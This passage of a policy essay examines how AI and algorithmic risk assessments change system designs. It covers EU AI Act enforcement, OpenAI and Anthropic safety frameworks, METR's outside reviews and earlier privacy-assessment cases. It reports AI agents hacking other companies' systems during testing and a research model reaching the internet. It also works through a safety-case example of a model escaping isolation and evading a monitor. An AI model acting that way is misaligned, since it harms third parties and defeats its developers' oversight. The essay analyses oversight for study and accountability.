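- demand information and documents;
- get access to a model to test it;
- require the developer to reduce a risk;
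- in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model; and
- impose fines, with the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules.

The AI Office prefers to discuss its concerns with the developer first, in "technical compliance dialogues", and to use these powers if the talks fail.

The first real test came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into both developers. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month.

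Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption applies because the agents were part of testing. Under the Code, signatories should assess risks throughout development, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If these lawyers are right, the Commission could act on a bad report about a released model but might have no power over a dangerous experiment conducted before the release.

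### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Several developers wrote their own frameworks before the EU required anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the right safeguards are ready.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

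OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier offers little more than public sources do. A model in the highest can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

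To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first runs automated tests. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not establish one, so experts then examine the model more closely. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. This is cautious, but outsiders cannot easily predict such a judgement or show afterwards that it was wrong.

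### Safety cases and staged reviews

A safety case tries to show that a model is safe to train or release, which a test score doesn't do. It starts from a claim, such as "this training run will not damage anyone else's computers", and sets out the argument and evidence for it.

The argument for that claim might have two parts. First, the model cannot reach the internet. As evidence, the developer reports that testers tried 100 times to break the isolation and succeeded once. Second, if the model does escape, a monitor will detect it and stop it. In drills, the monitor missed one escape in ten. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt succeeds undetected.

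That figure is correct only if the two failures are independent. A model skilled enough to defeat the isolation may also be better at avoiding the monitor, so the true risk could be as high as 1 in 100. A reviewer can see this weakness because the argument is explicit. On an ordinary form, the developer might list "isolation" and "monitoring" in separate boxes, and nobody would ask how the two interact.

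OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new capabilities bring new and complex behaviour. Developers may have only weeks of experience with a new model, while aircraft engineers can draw on decades of data about how a part fails.

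OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, fits these arguments into three stages, with a review before a model moves to the next:

| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Training without live internet access, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Use by staff | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended, and close monitoring of what it does |
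| Release | Protection against misuse by customers and against harmful behaviour by the model itself, at scale |

The stages address a weakness of assessments tied to a product's launch, which come too late for any damage an AI agent does while its developer is still testing it.

### What assessments triggered and what incidents forced

The clearest case of an assessment triggering safeguards is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it could no longer clearly rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as it had for earlier models, although it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had done so. It therefore tightened security against theft of the model and added measures to block help with such weapons.

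On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards. The two releases make an unusually good comparison because Anthropic applied the same policy to both models and strengthened the safeguards only for the one whose risk it could not rule out. It had developed the stronger safeguards in advance, so the assessment mainly determined when it used them and on which model, which is still an engineering decision.

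Such safeguards are less certain to last, and a developer can believe for months that one works when it does not. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier judgement of chemical and biological risks.

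OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model are harder to attribute to either an assessment or an incident, because the two coincided. On 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, cites the Hugging Face incident and, separately, preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

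In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

| Decision | Assessment | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability | None cited |
| Pause of some training at OpenAI, August 2026 | Early evidence about Astra | Hugging Face |
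| Stronger safeguards for Astra, September 2026 | Critical threshold reached | May have added urgency |
| Second pause at OpenAI, September 2026 | None cited | A research model reached the internet |
| Training without live internet access | May have contributed | Very probably the main cause |

The timing of OpenAI's assessments helps explain why incidents forced so many changes. Its framework already required safeguards during development, but only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when the Hugging Face incident happened. The assessment rated models by what they could do, and OpenAI rated Astra only after one of its agents had broken into another company's systems.

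### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports on its models as a group. The 186-page report from August 2026 raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of these reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet.

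METR has reviewed the reports several times, with different levels of access. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to change the public version. This is evidence that outside review can correct an assessment, but not that it altered a model.

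In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers who know that the developer can block publication may still soften their criticism.

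METR had much better access for its November review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

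The disagreement was partly about wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are accurate, but "not yet" is more reassuring. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic did not credit METR.

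Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

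Outside review is spreading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape control. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would assess its models and safeguards on site. The arrangement has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

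The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also sets deadlines. Reuters reported in September that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor hired in December could start by recording how each company works at that point, which would make it possible to tell later whether the standards changed anything.

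### Who should set the thresholds

Critics object that developers write the thresholds, judge whether a model has reached them and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Two policy changes give this objection some support. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put into effect a revised safety policy that no longer required it to protect its models against theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle them. In August 2026 OpenAI rewrote its rules, calling its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

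Developers reply that a framework has to change as they learn what models can do. People writing a rule in 2023 could hardly have anticipated agents that break into other companies' systems during a test, and OpenAI revised its framework in response to a danger that had grown. The EU Code supports this argument, since it requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date and to log how and why they changed them. In a policy statement, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, and backed Californian bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors.

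The reply justifies revising thresholds, but not letting the developer alone decide when a revision is acceptable. A developer can describe a change as learning whether it tightens a rule after an incident or loosens one just before a launch. A public log of each change's date and direction would help to tell these cases apart. It would help less in a dispute over whether a model has reached a threshold, such as the one between METR and Anthropic. In such disputes, an outside reviewer with access to the private evidence would need to give a dated verdict before release, without the developer having a veto. The AI Office already has the legal power to demand that evidence for models on the EU market.

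## Why some assessments change designs and others do not

AI companies are not unusual in writing and applying their own thresholds. In all nine cases below except New York's bias audits, the organisation that builds or uses a system also assesses it. The first table compares how the assessments work. Its Amsterdam row describes what one city did, and the other rows describe rules or forms.

| Case | Who assesses | When | Against what | Who checks |
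|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Department | Start of design, then before launch | Scored questions | Peer reviewers, from Level II up |
| Dutch FRAIA | Project team | Any stage | Open questions | The official who decides on use |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City | Before and during the pilot | Several forms and the city's own fairness measure | Data protection officer, a city commission, Deloitte |
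| US federal rule | Agency | Before use, or by April 2026 for existing uses | Seven required topics | An employee outside the project |
| Microsoft's form | Product team | Before development | Open questions and 17 internal goals | Colleagues, plus a central office for sensitive uses |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Provider | Before sale | Legal requirements | Nobody before sale; authorities may check later |
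| EU medical software | Maker | Before sale | Legal requirements | Notified body, for most diagnostic software |
| New York's bias audits | Outside auditor | Within the year before use | A formula with no pass mark | City agency, mostly after complaints |
| Advanced models, EU Code | Developer | Before release | The developer's own risk tiers | Often outside evaluators; the AI Office gets the report |

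The second table shows what happens afterwards.

| Case | What the public sees | What follows from a bad result | What triggers a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | The version made before launch | More duties | A schedule, or a change in functions or scope |
| Dutch FRAIA | Whatever the organisation chooses to publish | The team should redesign or stop | The organisation decides |
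| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A register entry | The city retrained the model, then dropped it | Each new version |
| US federal rule | Inventory entries | An official may accept the risk | A set date or a major update |
| Microsoft's form | The blank form | The company decides | Each year, new use or release stage |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | A database entry | No lawful sale | A substantial modification |
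| EU medical software | The CE mark, but not the evidence | No certificate, so no sale | A significant change, or expiry within five years |
| New York's bias audits | A summary of the results | Nothing under this law | Each year |
| Advanced models, EU Code | At most a summary, unless the developer volunteers more | More safeguards, or no release | Usually every six months |

### Where the two kinds of assessment differ

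Impact and conformity assessments differ most clearly in what happens after a bad result. A provider may not sell a hiring tool if a conformity assessment finds that it fails a legal requirement, but a US agency whose impact assessment finds a serious risk may still go ahead if an official accepts that risk.

The two kinds of assessment also overlap in other ways. Canada's form is an impact assessment, but a team can treat its scoring threshold as a requirement to meet. The AI Act's conformity assessment requires providers to look for harms that the law does not list, as an impact assessment does. Developers of advanced models conduct open-ended investigations of risks and may have to withhold a model because of what they find. New York's audit fits neither kind well, because it uses a fixed formula but sets no standard to pass.

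An impact assessment can also add requirements to a conformity assessment. Suppose an employer talks to applicants and learns that the ranking tool marks down people with career gaps. The vendor could then require that qualified people with gaps reach the top 50 almost as often as other qualified applicants, and check every retrained version against that requirement. A single impact assessment could not protect applicants each time the tool is retrained, and a conformity assessment alone might never have covered career gaps. The vendor's test results would also help the next employer with its own impact assessment. The weakest step is getting the vendor to respond to the employer's finding, because Article 27 does not require a vendor to act on what an employer discovers.

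### What companies do with a duty to assess

The legal scholar Selbst separates two goals of impact assessment in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). One is to make developers think about harms early, while changes are still easy to make. The other is to record their decisions and reasons, so that regulators and the public can learn which design choices cause which problems.

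Selbst expects companies to weaken the first goal, which is to improve designs. Only the developers know enough to assess their system, so the law has to leave them a good deal of discretion, and companies will tend to use that discretion to limit their liability and protect their profits. A penalty for skipping the assessment does not improve the ones that companies complete. He therefore expects better designs only from organisations that already feel an obligation to society. He is more optimistic about the second goal, which is to give regulators records to learn from, because they can do so even if many companies comply only in part. In the long run, he thinks, the more conscientious companies may lead the others to follow their example.

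The cases support his pessimism about the first goal. Some US agencies reclassified their tools, and some New York employers decided that the audit law did not apply to them. His optimism about the second goal is justified only if the missing records resemble the ones regulators can see. New York's unpublished audits may differ from the published ones, because employers can keep poor results private.

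Reporting to a regulator in confidence, as the EU Code for advanced models provides, could reduce this problem. Selbst doubts that the benefits of full publication outweigh the drawbacks, because secretive companies would lobby against it and leave the substance out of their assessments. He also concedes that reformers may get only one chance to legislate, in which case a law aimed mainly at gathering information could be a mistake.

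### What counts as an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that the problem starts earlier, when a team chooses what to assess. They describe an "impact" as a stand-in for harm. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much of a toxin a project would add to a river, but the harm is the effect on a child who drinks the water. Connecting the two takes a chemist, a doctor and a psychologist. A team without the relevant knowledge may have no measure for a harm and so leave it out.

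Metcalf and colleagues' main example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar by the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants recorded, under the right to security, that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incite violence. They followed the official lists of human rights but, according to Metcalf and colleagues, never mentioned the refugee crisis. Even so, the assessment and public pressure led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including that of its commander-in-chief.

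The classroom experiment on stereotyping supports this argument, as does Canada's visa assessment, which did not treat waiting as a harm.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment makes a developer accountable only if someone else can judge it and demand changes. A company that judges its own assessment can gradually decide for itself what the law means.

### Two US agencies under the same duty

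Neither theory fully explains why one organisation takes a duty seriously while another does not. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared two US departments that planned to put similar radio chips in travel documents. A 2002 law required federal agencies to assess the effects on privacy before they developed or bought systems holding personal data. Under White House guidance, agencies were supposed to discuss alternatives and identify the choices they had made "as a result of performing the PIA" (the privacy impact assessment). Researchers would need a record of those choices to trace an assessment's effect.

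The State Department wanted each new passport to have a chip storing the details and photograph from the data page. Its published assessment was less than two pages long and mentioned neither the radio technology nor any risk to privacy. Staff had discussed "skimming" (reading a chip wirelessly without the owner's knowledge) as early as January 2003, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment.

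That same month, the department proposed leaving the chip's data unencrypted because the same information was printed on the passport page. It considered what the chip would reveal but ignored how someone could read it, a mistake that Metcalf and colleagues warn about. Someone with a skimmer could read the chip without opening the passport, and so pick out an American in a crowd.

After public criticism, the State Department added encryption, shielding in the passport cover, and a code that stops unauthorised readers from accessing the chip. The launch was a year late. The department never examined whether a radio chip was the right technology.

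The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left across a land border. Each chip would hold only a number linked to a database. The department published two assessments, of 8 and 33 pages, that described the threats to privacy and the measures to reduce them. Its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met with privacy and immigration groups, which asked, among other things, how visitors could correct wrong information. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the final design reflected issues raised in these meetings and in experts' comments.

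The department abandoned the chips in 2007 because a chip could not show that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessment contributed greatly to that decision, along with scrutiny from Congress, the public and an advisory committee.

The legal duty cannot explain the difference between the departments. In fact, the guidance let agencies choose whether to assess systems that held only foreigners' data, so Homeland Security did more than it had to. Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations:

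- Kelly had high rank, reported directly to the head of the department, and kept the White House from editing her office's assessments.
- Her staff included lawyers and technologists, some of whom worked inside the units that ran the programmes.
- She helped to create the advisory committee, whose outside experts examined the department's plans.

At the State Department, the senior privacy official was also in charge of general administration, and the post was vacant for over a year starting in 2005.

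The three explanations are plausible, but two programmes are too few to separate their effects. Homeland Security was also a new department, so Kelly had fewer established habits to overcome. She was also one of the study's sources. Her advantages did not reach the whole department, which lacked a complete and current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. The advocacy group CDT (2008) did find a broader difference in length, with most State Department assessments running to one or two pages, against 25 to 35 at Homeland Security.

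The study also suggests that design changes don't depend only on the quality of the assessment. The changes easiest to trace were made to the passport, which had the worse assessment, in response to critics outside the department.

### Data protection assessments in practice

Assessments like the State Department's seem to be common. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of how organisations use privacy assessments, including the DPIAs that EU law requires. Some describe assessments that teams did after settling the design, or that they finished and "put on a shelf". In one account, clients who disliked the recommendations pushed for wording that would hide the main problems from critics. In others, nobody made sure the organisation carried out the measures it had promised. But some developers became more aware of privacy and found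 it easier to turn legal principles into technical controls.

The review cannot show how common either outcome is. Only four of the 45 studies used a survey, and most of the others give little detail about their analysis. Iwaya and colleagues count how many studies mention a problem, not how many organisations have it. They also class a 2012 version of Bamberger and Mulligan's work as an opinion paper.

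Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed 29 people who had taken part in data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Only two said their organisation published the results, and five said the assessment team included representatives of the people affected. Seventeen said they reviewed an assessment when the process it covered changed, and two said they never reviewed one. The same number, 17, rated their assessments as good or very good.

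The sample is small, and Hansen and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so ordinary practice may well be worse. As with the Dutch pilots, the respondents' satisfaction is little evidence of whether designs changed. In January 2024, more than 20 years after the US law on privacy assessments, the White House budget office was still asking the public how the assessments could reduce risk more effectively, including the risks from AI, according to comments by the advocacy group EPIC (2024).

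### A camera project in San José

A project in San José, California, shows how an assessment and outside pressure can combine. In July 2023 the city council asked staff to test whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle, drove it through one district and gave companies the images to train their software. The software was meant to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in.

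Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe the assessment that their research institute, Data & Society, was carrying out with the city's privacy office and community groups. Many residents feared the city would use the system to punish homeless people rather than help them find housing. Before the assessment was finished, The Guardian revealed the project on its front page, and a public outcry followed. The city then dropped the detection of tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety.

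What a model should detect is an engineering decision. Young and Kneese give the newspaper most of the credit for getting the city to act, although the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents. But road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, so the city had an alternative ready when it needed one. The account comes from the assessors, which makes their modesty about their own influence more believable. Nobody can know what the city would have done with the finished assessment if the newspaper had not published first.

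### Timing

Late assessments come when little of the design can still be changed, as in most of the Dutch pilots. Early assessments can miss impacts that appear only in use. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, by Watkins, Moss and colleagues, points out that the timing of an assessment determines which impacts assessors can see. Before launch, they have to rely on sources such as earlier cases and laboratory tests. Amsterdam, for example, removed age from its model during development, but only the live pilot showed that the bias had reversed.

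An organisation therefore needs at least two assessments, one while it can still choose a different design and one after it has seen the system at work. Canada requires the first, along with later reviews. Good timing doesn't help, though, if the organisation fails to act. The US State Department, for example, knew about skimming for two years before it ordered a test.

### Pass marks and stop rules

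Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that thresholds help assessments change designs. The company had decided in advance which findings would trigger which safeguards, so it had little left to argue about.

Other thresholds work less well because they measure something other than the system's behaviour. Canada's 80% cutoff counts the safeguards that a department reports, and the US stop rule applies most clearly to missing paperwork. EU data protection law is more demanding, because an organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing the data if a DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures. This gives the organisation a good reason to reduce the risk, but also a reason to report it as low.

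A pass mark can also be set at the wrong level. Metcalf and colleagues cite limits on lead exposure that regulators once considered safe, although exposure at those levels later proved harmful to children's thinking and behaviour. Because organisations tend to aim for whatever level the rule sets, a badly chosen limit can do more damage than a duty that is only vaguely defined.

### Independent expertise

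An assessor's independence alone does not explain much about why some assessments change designs. Amsterdam's reviewers, including an outside consultancy, approved a biased model, and the auditors of the PIP breast implants missed the manufacturer's fraud.

Kelly, by contrast, worked inside the department she assessed. She had access to the programmes, protection from superiors who might rewrite her conclusions, and a place among the decision-makers. Few assessors have all three. One practitioner in the review by Iwaya and colleagues observed that both in-house staff and consultants depend for their living on pleasing whoever pays them.

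The most useful expertise may also not be technical. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients and advocates got variables removed from the model.

### Publication

Homeland Security published its assessments while outsiders could still influence the design, and experts' comments on them did influence it. The State Department published a summary after it had proposed its rule. Canada asks departments to publish the version they complete just before launch, which is also too late for most objections to matter.

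The best evidence that publicity changes designs comes from audits that nobody commissioned. The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, tested face recognition products from major companies and reported that they were least accurate for women with dark skin. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared those products with others that the first audit had not covered. Metcalf and colleagues report that the products from the first audit were significantly less biased than the others. The other products had no earlier results, so part of the gap may have existed before the first audit.

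That audit named products and gave figures that buyers could compare. New York's audits also contain figures, but the employers publish the results themselves.

### Outside pressure

Outside pressure is the most common condition among the documented changes. Criticism preceded the changes to the passport, newspaper coverage preceded San José's, and political objections helped end Smart Check. OpenAI paused training after its own systems caused incidents.

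Courts can make the pressure more regular. Bamberger and Mulligan recount that many US agencies resisted environmental impact statements at first, but began to take them seriously after judges halted projects and a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidelines. By 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) argues that the public would need the right to sue over algorithmic assessments and access to the documents behind them. The current US rule for federal agencies gives the public no such right.

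Pressure can also work against assessment. Business groups helped persuade Colorado to drop its impact assessments before they began. In the years after the 2001 attacks, privacy officials risked being blamed if a terrorist got through. Journalists can investigate only a few systems, and they are more likely to choose a camera that detects tents than a program that sorts benefit files.

Kelly could make problems public without waiting for a newspaper to uncover them. She insisted on reporting directly to Congress and spoke openly to the press, even when this made her department look bad. Colleagues who ignored her objections knew that outsiders might soon hear about those objections.
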